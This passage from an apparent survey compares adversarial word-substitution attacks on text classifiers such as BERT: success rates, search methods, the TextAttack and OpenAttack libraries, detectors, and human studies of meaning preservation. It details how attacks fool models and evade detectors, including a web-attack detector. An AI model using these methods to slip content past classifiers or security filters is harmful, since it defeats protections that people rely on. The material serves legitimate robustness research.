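| Dataset | Attack | After-attack accuracy | Words changed | Increase in grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 0.5% |
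| IMDB | Context-aware attack | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0.38% |
| MR | TextFooler | 11.5% | 16.7% | 1.26% |
| MR | Context-aware attack | 10.7% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SNLI | TextFooler | 4.0% | 18.5% | 9.7% |
| SNLI | Context-aware attack | 3.6% | 18.9% | 1.9% |

The attack did only slightly more damage than TextFooler on the short texts, but it caused far fewer grammatical errors, especially on SNLI. In "Vile and tacky are best adjectives to describe it", TextFooler replaced "adjectives" with "qualifier", while the new attack used "words". Its IMDB result is slightly better than BERT-Attack's 11.4%, even with the additional checks. Maheshwary and colleagues concede that some candidates are still not synonyms, and that running BERT again for each word makes the attack slow.

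### Can software spot the new words?

Replacements proposed by one language model should be more probable under another. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a detector that flags texts with high perplexity under GPT-2. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts, the detector caught 69.5% of the AG's News items altered by TextFooler but only 23.0% of those altered by BAE.

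A different detector uses ELECTRA, a model trained to spot words that a small masked language model has swapped into a text. BAE swaps words in a very similar way. The detector hides the five most suspicious words and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 97.5% of TextFooler's items and 98.1% of BAE's. Words proposed by BERT are therefore harder to detect by fluency alone, but a model trained to look for substitutions can still detect them.

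## Which attack was strongest once the comparison was fair?

Most of the attack papers report results on IMDB reviews, but some give a success rate and others give only the model's accuracy before and after the attack. The table puts the main published figures on one scale.

| Target | Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | TextFooler | 99.7% | 5.1% | accuracy, 89.8% to 0.3% |
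| LSTM | Genetic attack | 97% | 14.7% | success rate |
| LSTM | BERT-Attack | 88.6% | 2.7% | accuracy, 89.8% to 10.2% |
| LSTM | TextBugger | 86.7% | 6.9% | success rate |
| BERT | BERT-Attack | 87.5% | 4.4% | accuracy, 90.9% to 11.4% |
| BERT | TextFooler | 85.0% | 6.1% | accuracy, 90.9% to 13.6% |
| BERT | Genetic attack | 49.7% | 4.9% | accuracy, 90.9% to 45.7% |

At face value, TextFooler was the strongest attack on LSTMs and BERT-Attack the strongest on BERT, though BERT-Attack led by only 22 reviews out of 909. The genetic attack's figure against BERT is the least certain, because Li, Ma and colleagues based it on only 50 reviews. If, as seems likely, they excluded reviews that BERT had misclassified before the attack, the genetic attack's success rate was 54.3%.

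### Why the table is not a ranking

The attacks in the table were tested under different conditions. TextBugger's figure is for its white-box version. The genetic attack worked on reviews cut to 100 words and could change at most 20 words in each. TextFooler worked on whole reviews, which average 215 words, and had no limit on how many words it could change. BERT-Attack's usual limit was 40% of the words, or 86 in an average review. The attacks also used different methods to reject bad substitutes. Against BERT, the average number of queries ranged from 454 for BERT-Attack to 6,493 for the genetic attack.

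Such differences can matter more than the choice of attack. The genetic attack has at least four published success rates against BERT on IMDB. The table gives 49.7%, Zang and colleagues measured 87.5%, Yu and colleagues measured 50.9%, and *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) reports 46.7%. The highest and lowest are 41 points apart, compared with 38 points between the best and worst attacks on BERT in the table. Zang and colleagues let the attack change a quarter of the words, and Yu and colleagues stopped it after 2,000 queries. Morris, Lifland and colleagues tested a faster version, with a stricter language-model check, on 100 reviews.

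### The four parts of an attack

The TextAttack library, released in May 2020, makes these differences explicit by building every attack from four parts: the constraints, the search method, a *goal function* and a *transformation*. The goal function determines whether the model's output counts as a success and scores how close a failed attempt came. The transformation generates the possible changes.

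These are the two best-known synonym attacks in that form:

| Part | Genetic attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Swap a word for one of its 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours | Swap a word for one of its 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours |
| Constraints | At most 20% of words changed; word similarity of at least 0.75; only the four candidates that best fit the context | Word similarity of at least 0.5; same part of speech, though nouns and verbs may replace each other; minimum sentence similarity |
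| Search method | Genetic algorithm with 60 texts and up to 20 generations | Rank words by deleting them, then replace them greedily |

Word similarity here is the cosine between two word vectors. The genetic attack's own limit is a squared distance of 0.5. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so this limit corresponds to a cosine of 0.75. TextFooler therefore accepts much looser synonyms and considers more of them. TextAttack's version of the genetic attack, unlike the original, can replace each word only once.

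A researcher can build a new attack by keeping three parts of an existing one and replacing the fourth. TextFooler with the genetic algorithm explores the same permitted texts more thoroughly. Replacing TextFooler's list of neighbours with BERT's predictions for a hidden word gives an attack very close to BAE. With a different goal function, TextFooler can attack a translation model and try to change every word of its output.

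The transformation and the constraints together define the *search space*, the set of altered texts that an attack may submit. The search space limits the success rate. If no permitted combination of synonyms changes the label for 40 out of 100 reviews, no search method can succeed on more than 60% of them. A better search brings the attack closer to this limit, while looser constraints raise it.

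TextFooler and BERT-Attack have nearly the same search method, so the small gap between them in the IMDB table says little about search.

### Two libraries of attacks

TextAttack started with 16 published attacks and 82 trained models to run them on. A user can run each attack with a single command, and can also target any other classifier that takes a list of texts and returns scores. The same parts can alter texts to enlarge a training set or to train a model to resist attacks.

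When Morris and colleagues ran the attacks on the library's own models, some results differed considerably from the published ones. TextFooler fooled BERT on all 100 IMDB reviews in their sample, compared with the 85.0% implied by the original figures. On AG's News it succeeded on 79.5% of texts, down from 86.7% in the original test. The attack was nominally the same, but the trained BERT models and the test texts were different.

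The library also stores the model's outputs so that it doesn't have to run the model twice on the same text. This avoids many queries in attacks that keep a population of texts. Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020), in *TextAttack*, a second paper with that title, measured the saving on 100 sentences from SST. The genetic attack made an average of 1,029 queries per sentence, 736 of which repeated earlier ones. For particle swarm optimisation, 3,080 of 3,745 were repeats. With stored outputs, the genetic attack would therefore need only 293 queries and particle swarm optimisation 665, so a comparison of query counts depends on whether it includes repeats.

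TextAttack's project page advises against comparing the library's ready-made attacks directly, because their constraints differ. The page lists 21 attacks, including one that inserts invisible characters. The developers still maintain the library and released version 0.3.11 in August 2026. It can now also alter the prompts users send to a large language model. An earlier update, version 0.3.9, extended it to Chinese, according to QData's *Releases*, the project's change log.

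A second library, OpenAttack, followed in September 2020. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020) argue that TextAttack's four parts suit attacks on words and letters but not attacks that rewrite a whole sentence. Their library imposes less structure, and three of its 15 attacks are sentence-level. It has supported Chinese from the start and can attack several texts in parallel. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) likewise describes TextAttack as more rigorous and OpenAttack as more flexible.

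Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 attacks on one BERT model, using 1,000 sentences from SST that it had classified correctly and a limit of 500 queries per sentence. These are the results for the attacks described earlier:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 131 | 5.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 52 | 2.4 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 82% | 178 | 102.4 |
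| PWWS | 78% | 125 | 5.3 |
| BAE | 77% | 103 | 3.0 |
| HotFlip | 47% | 105 | 2.8 |
| DeepWordBug | 46% | 22 | 1.0 |
| Genetic attack | 36% | 242 | 54.1 |
| TextBugger | 25% | 150 | 8.5 |

This comparison is fairer than the IMDB table because every attack was run against the same target classifier, on the same texts and with the same query limit. The limit hurt the genetic attack most, since 500 queries cover only about two of its 20 generations. But each attack kept its own constraints, so a high rank may still reflect looser constraints as well as better search.

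Some of the text quality measurements also look wrong. BAE reportedly changed 68% of the words in a sentence with an average of 5.4 edits, but changing that share of a 20-word sentence would take at least 14.

### The same constraints for both searches

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) made the swap described above by putting the genetic algorithm into TextFooler. They then compared the two searches again under much stricter constraints, with thresholds based on human judgements of meaning and an added grammar checker. The target was BERT, and the texts were 1,000 of the short MR reviews.

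| Constraints | Search method | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy with ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| Stricter | Greedy with ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Stricter | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better under both sets of constraints, although TextFooler's published results had suggested the opposite. Its 3.9-point lead under TextFooler's constraints is probably real, but its 1.4-point lead under the stricter ones comes from about a dozen reviews and could be chance. It also used 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many under the stricter ones.

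Changing the constraints had a far larger effect than changing the search. With the greedy search, the stricter constraints lowered the success rate by 80.5 points.

Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler had appeared stronger than the genetic attack because its constraints were more lenient. Their experiment supports this only by ruling out a better search as the explanation. They never ran TextFooler's search under the genetic attack's own constraints. Some of TextFooler's advantage may also have come from considering 50 neighbours per word, compared with the genetic attack's eight.

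### Six search methods in three search spaces

Some of the same researchers ran a broader test in *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020). They complain that papers often introduce a new search method together with a new search space. For example, Jin and colleagues compared TextFooler with the genetic attack, although TextFooler filtered texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic attack used a language model. Yoo and colleagues consider a 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues a worse case. Zhang and colleagues claimed that it beat the genetic attack, but it had no constraints to preserve meaning, and Yoo and colleagues could not reproduce the results. They credit the papers on PWWS and particle swarm optimisation with keeping the search space constant, but only for a few competing methods.

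Their own test used three search spaces, with substitutes taken from the counter-fitted vectors, HowNet or WordNet. In each, a replacement had to be the same part of speech as the original word, and the attack could replace each word only once. The altered text also had to score at least 0.9 for similarity to the original, measured by BERTScore for the first two spaces and by the Universal Sentence Encoder for WordNet. The counter-fitted space also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between the two words, which is far stricter than TextFooler's rule.

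Yoo and colleagues also fixed the genetic and particle swarm search methods, which could originally break the constraints when they combined two texts. The new versions check the combined text, so neither method can gain from invalid texts.

The six methods were greedy search, beam search, ranking words by the effect of hiding or deleting them, PWWS, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimisation. As a control, the researchers replaced words in random order. Greedy search here means the version Kuleshov and colleagues used, which tries every substitute for every word before each replacement.

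Greedy search needs more queries than ranking, and the gap widens as texts get longer. Suppose every word has eight substitutes and the attack must replace three words in a 20-word sentence. Greedy search tries 20 × 8 substitutions, then 19 × 8, then 18 × 8, for a total of 456 queries. Ranking takes 20 queries to order the words and 3 × 8 to replace them, for a total of 44. If the attack must replace ten words in a 150-word review, greedy search takes 11,640 queries and ranking takes 230. A beam search of width eight can take almost eight times as many queries as greedy search.

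The targets were BERT and an LSTM, and the texts came from Yelp, MR and, for BERT only, SNLI. The table shows the success rates against BERT on Yelp, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

| Search method | Counter-fitted vectors | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 72.3% (279) | 53.9% (118) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 91.9% (364) | 54.3% (238) |
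| PWWS | 35.3% (259) | 95.1% (1,300) | 58.2% (395) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 93.2% (3,668) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 95.6% (19,810) | 67.3% (9,674) |
| Genetic | 37.6% (5,098) | 89.3% (11,015) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 96.6% (62,346) | 74.9% (28,971) |

The source of the substitutes matters more than the search method. Replacing words in random order succeeded on 72.3% of reviews with HowNet substitutes, while the best search succeeded on 47.2% with counter-fitted neighbours. A paper that introduced random order and HowNet together could therefore have reported a large improvement over particle swarm optimisation.

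Particle swarm optimisation and the wider beam search were generally the most successful methods. The swarm's success rate was only 1.2% higher than the beam search's on average across all the tests, and it needed 6.3 times as many queries even with one extreme case excluded. The genetic algorithm did poorly, using more queries than the wider beam search in 11 of 15 tests and achieving a higher success rate in only one. PWWS was also hard to justify, since greedy search beat it by an average of 2.5% and used fewer queries in 8 of the 15 tests.

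Beam search also changed the fewest words. To keep this comparison fair, Yoo and colleagues counted only texts on which every method had succeeded. For BERT on Yelp with counter-fitted neighbours, the wider beam search changed 3.2% of the words, the genetic algorithm 5.1%, particle swarm optimisation 6.6% and ranking by deletion 6.9%. Particle swarm optimisation had a higher success rate than beam search but changed about twice as many words per review.

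The researchers then measured how many texts each method had successfully attacked within a given number of queries, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter texts. At the lowest query limits, random order beat ranking, because ranking uses one query per word before it replaces anything. Ranking then moved ahead on Yelp and MR, but greedy and beam search overtook it at higher limits. The genetic and swarm searches lagged behind. On SNLI, where hypotheses have about eight words, ranking did not save enough queries to make up for those it used at the start.

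Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and ranking for anything longer than a few sentences. If only the success rate matters, they recommend beam search or particle swarm optimisation for long texts.

### When a random choice does almost as well

On SNLI with counter-fitted neighbours, the choice of search method hardly affected the success rate. Random order fooled BERT on 18.3% of sentence pairs with five queries per pair, while particle swarm optimisation fooled it on 20.1% with 1,248. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why.

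They had set out to adapt an image attack that estimates gradients from queries. Their version replaces a word with several of its neighbours in turn, measures how each one changes the classifier's score, and combines the results into a direction. It then moves the word's vector in that direction and chooses the nearest real word. It stops early if one of the sampled neighbours changes the label. Under Yoo and colleagues' constraints for counter-fitted neighbours, this method succeeded on 20.4% of MR reviews, about the same as the existing searches.

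Berger and colleagues then tried much cruder methods. The simplest goes through the words in random order, inserts one randomly chosen neighbour at each position, and keeps it if it brings the model closer to a wrong label. A variant always picks the neighbour furthest from the original word, on the grounds that if all permitted words are equally acceptable, the least similar one should do the most damage. Another goes through the text repeatedly, trying random neighbours until the label changes or it reaches a limit. These are the results against BERT on MR:

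| Method | Success with constraints | Queries | Success without constraints | Queries | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neighbour | 11.5% | 5 | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Furthest neighbour | 12.3% | 5 | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Repeated random neighbours | 17.3% | 15 | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Ranking by deletion | 17.0% | 30 | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy | 20.6% | 35 | 100.0% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
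| Particle swarm | 22.0% | 2,456 | 100.0% | 4,010 | 10.5% |

With the constraints in place, trying a single random neighbour per word achieved about half the success rate of the swarm with less than 1/400 of the queries. Choosing substitutes cleverly gains little because there are so few to choose from. The counter-fitted vectors cover 65,713 words, and at a minimum cosine of 0.9, the average word has 0.72 neighbours. Words with any neighbours have 2.63 on average, and the other constraints remove some of those.

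Without constraints, nearly every search succeeds on nearly every text. Berger and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks prevent meaningful research on search methods, because the constraints are too strict and the models are too easy to fool without them.

Their evidence supports this for the two settings they tested, but those settings are the extremes. In Yoo and colleagues' HowNet space, which lies between them, the choice of search method made a large difference. On MR, random order fooled BERT on 48.8% of reviews, ranking by deletion on 53.6%, greedy search on 78.6% and particle swarm optimisation on 82.4%.

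The crude methods also look good mainly because the table's first measure is the success rate. A better search is useful partly because it changes fewer words. Without constraints, greedy search changed 9.2% of the words, while repeatedly trying random neighbours changed 37.5%. After that many unfiltered substitutions, a reader may well label the review differently.

The tests by Morris, Yoo and Berger and their colleagues all ran on TextAttack, so an error in the library could affect all of them. Even with the same library, their query counts don't always match. For the genetic algorithm on MR with counter-fitted neighbours, Yoo and colleagues report 516 queries and Berger and colleagues report 2,659, although the constraints were the same.

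### What an extra success costs

How much searching is worthwhile depends on the purpose of the attack. On Yelp reviews with counter-fitted neighbours, replacing the ranking method with particle swarm optimisation fools BERT on about 13 more reviews in every 100 but takes about a hundred times as many queries. The extra queries would seldom be worthwhile for someone attacking a paid service or someone who needs thousands of altered texts to train a model.

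A researcher measuring how well a model resists attack has the opposite concern, because a weak search makes the model look stronger than it is. On MR with HowNet substitutes, ranking by deletion failed on 46.4% of reviews and particle swarm optimisation failed on 17.6%, so ranking missed a permitted alteration in at least 28.8% of reviews. A high after-attack accuracy shows only that one search failed, and a more thorough search may succeed.

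Some recent papers follow these rules of comparison more closely than others. In 2026, Guo, Zhong and colleagues gave LBA and the hard-label genetic attack the same query limits, but Singh and colleagues tested GAversary under looser constraints than BAE. In 2025, Enhos and colleagues did not include dictionary building in their query counts.

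## Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

An attack's success rate measures how often it changes the model's label, but not whether the original label is still correct for the altered text. Most attack papers therefore included a small study in which people read the altered texts, and the results mostly suggested that the meaning was preserved. Later studies used stricter questions and found that many of the texts no longer meant the same thing.

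### The attack papers' own studies

The usual test was to ask people to label the altered texts. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists how many people took part in each study. TextBugger's study had 297 participants, but most of the others had fewer than ten, and the DeepWordBug paper had no human study.

| Attack | Texts | Readers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
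| HotFlip | 300 altered and 300 unaltered news items | at least 3 per item | median accuracy 87.49% on unaltered items, 85.71% on altered ones |
| Genetic attack | 100 altered IMDB reviews | 20 | 92.3% of answers matched the original label |
| TextBugger | altered reviews and comments | 297 | 94.9% of altered texts labelled correctly |
| TextFooler | 100 MR sentences | 2 | 92% agreement between labels before and after |
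| TextFooler | 100 SNLI pairs | 2 | 85% agreement |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB reviews | 3 | accuracy 91% on unaltered texts, 85% on altered ones |
| BERT-Attack | MultiNLI pairs | 3 | accuracy 90% on unaltered texts, 70% on altered ones |

Ebrahimi and colleagues had people label both unaltered and altered texts, and found that HotFlip's letter changes lowered readers' accuracy by less than two percentage points. For the genetic attack, readers' labels matched the original ones 92.3% of the time, but there is no comparable figure for the unaltered reviews, and readers might have mislabelled some of those too.

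The two sentence-pair tasks had the worst results. With BERT-Attack, readers' accuracy on MultiNLI fell by 20 points, so the attack may have changed the correct label of about one pair in five. Changing one noun can be enough to change the label of such a pair. A film review usually contains several signs of the writer's opinion, so a reader can tell that a 100-word review is hostile even if 15 of its words make no sense. Correct labels from readers are therefore weak evidence that a review kept its meaning.

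Two of the papers also report judges' ratings of similarity. Jin and colleagues had judges rate each sentence altered by TextFooler as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). The average was 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI. The judges also rated grammar from 1 to 5, and the average fell only from 4.22 for the original sentences to 4.01 for the altered ones on MR, and from 4.50 to 4.27 on SNLI.

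Alzantot and colleagues used a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and reviews altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.23. They describe the difference from the originals as small, but 2.23 is close to the scale's midpoint of 2.5.

### Four kinds of constraint

In April 2020, Morris and colleagues proposed four kinds of constraint that an altered text might have to satisfy. They illustrated the constraints with the opening line of a Shakespeare sonnet, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

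- *Semantics*: the meaning must stay the same. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this constraint.
- *Grammaticality*: the change must not introduce grammatical errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
- *Overlap*: the two texts must share most of their characters. Writing "5umm3r's" and garbling "compare" as well breaks this one.
- *Non-suspicion*: a reader must not suspect that anyone altered the text. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning, but Shakespeare never used the word "gonna".

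An attacker may need only some of these properties. Someone who wants to get a plagiarised essay past a detector needs good grammar. People who download a pirated document may know that someone has altered it and not care, as long as they can still understand it.

Preserving the meaning usually preserves the correct label. But if a classifier has to distinguish Modern English from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" changes the correct label without changing the meaning.

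### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues asked judges to rate the statement that the changes preserved the passage's meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum for a valid attack. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

The TextFooler figure covers IMDB, Yelp and MR, while the genetic attack's covers only IMDB. On IMDB alone, TextFooler averaged 3.41, so the choice of datasets doesn't explain its lead. Morris and colleagues suggest that TextFooler's sentence similarity check helped. Another possible reason is that the original genetic attack could replace the same word several times, moving further from its original meaning.

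Some of the misclassifications TextFooler causes are hard to count as errors by the model. One review says that the filmmakers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". The attack turned this into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT changed its label from positive to negative. Because "baffling" and "sappy" are both criticisms, many readers would also label the altered review negative. In another review, the attack changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

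These scores are much lower than those in the attack papers, partly because the question was different. People may call two sentences similar when only one word differs, even if that word reverses the meaning, as when "good" becomes "bad".

Rescaled to a common range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the genetic attack's ratings are 0.59 for similarity and about 0.43 for preserved meaning. TextFooler's ratings on MR are 0.91 for similarity and 0.59 for preserved meaning. The wording can't explain the whole gap, because the studies also used different judges and samples and, in TextFooler's case, different target models.

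Morris and colleagues also ran LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, on the texts before and after each attack. It found more errors after the attack in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 texts, errors like "a grates", with "a" before a plural, rose from 20 to 294, and errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 to 328.

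In a third test, judges saw real and altered MR sentences and tried to tell them apart. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

### TextFooler with stricter rules

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed that its texts kept their meaning. The minimum similarity between a word and its replacement rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and the minimum sentence similarity score rose to 0.98. The attack also rejected any text in which LanguageTool found new errors. These are the stricter constraints under which the same researchers compared greedy and genetic search. The table shows what they did to the original attack on BERT:

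| Dataset | Meaning score, original | Meaning score, adjusted | Success rate, original | Success rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not tested | not tested | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI | not tested | not tested | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Judges also found the new texts harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time on MR instead of 69.2%. Morris and colleagues conclude that models are "relatively robust" to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar.

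That conclusion depends heavily on the limit on word similarity. Dropping only that limit raised the success rate to between 52.9% and 87.1%, depending on the dataset. Dropping only the sentence similarity score raised it to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and dropping only the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. Berger and colleagues later found that at a minimum word similarity of 0.9, the average word has fewer than one permitted replacement. The adjusted attack therefore fails largely because it has so few words to try, and BERT might do worse against a careful human writer with a thesaurus.

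The strict rules also let through some bad replacements. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* reports that the adjusted attack often just changes the form of a verb, because different forms of one word have very similar vectors. LanguageTool, the grammar checker meant to catch such errors, found an average of only 0.97 errors per text when the researchers put an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form. The adjusted attack's reported rate of new grammatical errors is 0% only because it discards every text in which LanguageTool finds one.

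### A more favourable comparison

TextFooler also did well in *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020), which compared six attacks on sentiment classifiers. The researchers argue that a stronger attack usually produces worse text, so they adjusted each attack until it lowered the classifier's accuracy by about the same amount. Three attacks that change word vectors and then map them back to real words mostly produced nonsense, and the researchers left them out of the human study.

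Crowd workers read a sample of 50 altered reviews from each of the other three attacks: TextFooler, HotFlip's word-swapping version, and TYC, which moves word vectors but replaces words one at a time. They judged whether each altered review was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it sounded, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. To take part, workers had to score at least 80% on a quiz.

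On Yelp reviews of up to 50 words, only TextFooler produced good paraphrases. Even when the attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to about 70%, human raters found the altered reviews slightly more natural than the unaltered ones. Xu and colleagues rate TextFooler as generally the best attack across their criteria.

In its original test, the attack cut BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 6.6%, but Xu and colleagues let it replace at most seven words and stopped it once accuracy had fallen to about 70%. Their sample therefore probably contained the reviews that were easiest to alter well.

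They also conclude that all the attacks "cheat" to some extent by reversing a review's sentiment. But for HotFlip and TextFooler, the workers agreed with the original sentiment more often when the attack was stronger, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

### Judging one replacement at a time

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, suspected that people comparing two long, nearly identical texts don't check the details, so they showed crowd workers individual replacements from attacks on BERT, using AG's News and Yelp. For each of four attacks, the workers rated 100 word pairs without context and another 100 inside a highlighted 11-word stretch of text. They rated their agreement that the meaning stayed the same from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

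| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, words in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BERT-Attack and BAE did worst, although they use a language model precisely so that new words will suit the sentence.

PWWS's score fell the most when the workers saw the context. Its synonyms come from WordNet, which lists "urge" as a synonym of "recommend", but not for the sense used in "I highly recommend it". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* examined 26,600 replacements that PWWS made on AG's News. Only 20.2% were synonyms for the sense used in the text, and 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. The researchers used software to identify each word's sense, and its mistakes may have inflated the 75.4% figure.

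Hauser and colleagues then estimated how many whole texts keep their meaning. They counted a replacement as valid if its average rating was at least 5, and a text as valid only if all its replacements were. If a share p of replacements is valid, a text with i replacements is valid with probability pⁱ. For p = 0.24, this gives 24% of texts with one replacement, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Averaging over the number of words each attack changed, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes are valid, slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. They based their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning on these estimates.

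The formula assumes that good and bad replacements are randomly distributed across texts. Suppose every text has two replacements and a quarter of all replacements are good. If they are randomly distributed, about 6% of texts have two good ones. But if some texts are easier to paraphrase and all the good replacements are in those texts, the share could be as high as 25%.

Hauser and colleagues acknowledge the assumption but believe their estimate is generous. Most of the attacks choose the most similar candidate for the final replacement, which raises the average, and readers probably become less forgiving as the changes add up. Even if the true share is several times their estimate, most of the texts would fail this test. The test is strict, though, because one poor synonym in an 80-word review invalidates the whole text, even if the correct label stays the same.

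### A study with 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies. They collected more than 3,000 original and altered texts of up to 50 words, using nine attacks on DistilBERT and three sets of film and service reviews. Of the 378 participants, 178 came through university networks and sites such as LinkedIn, and the rest through a paid survey platform. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, labeled the sentiment of each, and said whether they thought a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they compared altered texts with the originals and rated whether the meaning had survived, on a scale from 1 (no) to 4 (yes).

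| Attack | Labelled correctly | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | not applicable |
| Genetic attack, improved version | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Genetic attack, faster version | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
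| Particle swarm with HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.7 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.7 |

Across all nine attacks, participants gave 28.1% of the altered texts the wrong label. They mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points. For the first four attacks in the table, the difference from unaltered texts was too small to rule out chance. For BAE and CLARE, participants did little better than random guessing.

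The four attacks that Hauser and colleagues also studied rank in the same order, with TextFooler best, followed by PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE. Both studies, which used different questions and different readers, therefore found that attacks that take their words from BERT damage the meaning more than TextFooler does. CLARE's developers had reached the opposite result by comparing sentence similarity scores.

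Participants judged 60.3% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, and in those texts they identified 45.3% of the replaced words. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear, compared with 25.5% of those they rated clearest.

The sample may make the attacks look clumsier than they usually are. Dyrmishi and colleagues selected texts evenly across perturbation rates of up to 40%, or up to 20% for the two genetic attacks, so heavily altered texts were probably more common than in an attack's normal output. Participants found such texts more suspicious and less clear. But the perturbation rate had no measurable effect on whether people chose the correct label, so the sampling probably affects the first column of the table less.

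### Why a similarity score misses a decisive word

A single word contributes only a small part of the vector that an encoder assigns to a text. Suppose a simplified encoder adds up the vectors of 20 words, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word with an unrelated one leaves 19 of the 20 vectors in place, so the cosine between the old and new sums is 19/20 = 0.95. If the new word's vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the old one's, as might happen with "good" and "bad", the result is (19 + 0.6)/20 = 0.98, which would meet even the adjusted attack's threshold.

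*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* tested the Universal Sentence Encoder on AG's News items that TextFooler had attacked, replacing up to ten words at the positions TextFooler had chosen. Antonyms lowered the similarity score about as much as synonyms did. Even with random common words, the score stayed roughly above 0.80, while many attacks set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Other encoders behaved similarly, and scores were higher still when the encoder processed the whole text instead of a 15-word stretch. The paper notes that most encoders are not trained to distinguish sentences that share most of their words.

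Measuring the similarity between two individual words with counter-fitted vectors catches other mistakes. It scores 0.98 at separating synonyms from antonyms, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but only 0.63 at separating synonyms for the right sense of a word from synonyms for the wrong sense.

Similarity scores are better for comparing candidate replacements than for confirming that a text has kept its meaning. Hauser and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept a replacement when either its word similarity or its sentence similarity score was high, and Xu and colleagues found that sentence scores broadly agreed with their readers' judgments. But in Hauser and colleagues' test, BAE had the highest minimum sentence similarity of the four attacks, at 0.936, and still got the lowest human ratings.

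Some recent papers state this limit explicitly. In *WADBERT*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test a detector of malicious web requests against several of these attacks. TextFooler and BERT-Attack changed the detector's label for between 15.8% and 26.5% of requests, with average similarity scores between 0.92 and 0.97. The researchers caution that such scores don't guarantee that an altered request is still valid or still does what the hacker intended. For example, a malicious request may contain the command "alert('hello')", which makes a visitor's browser run the hacker's code. If an attack replaced "alert" with its synonym "warning", the command would do nothing, because browsers have no built-in command of that name. A researcher could check whether an altered request still works by sending it to a test website, without needing human judges.

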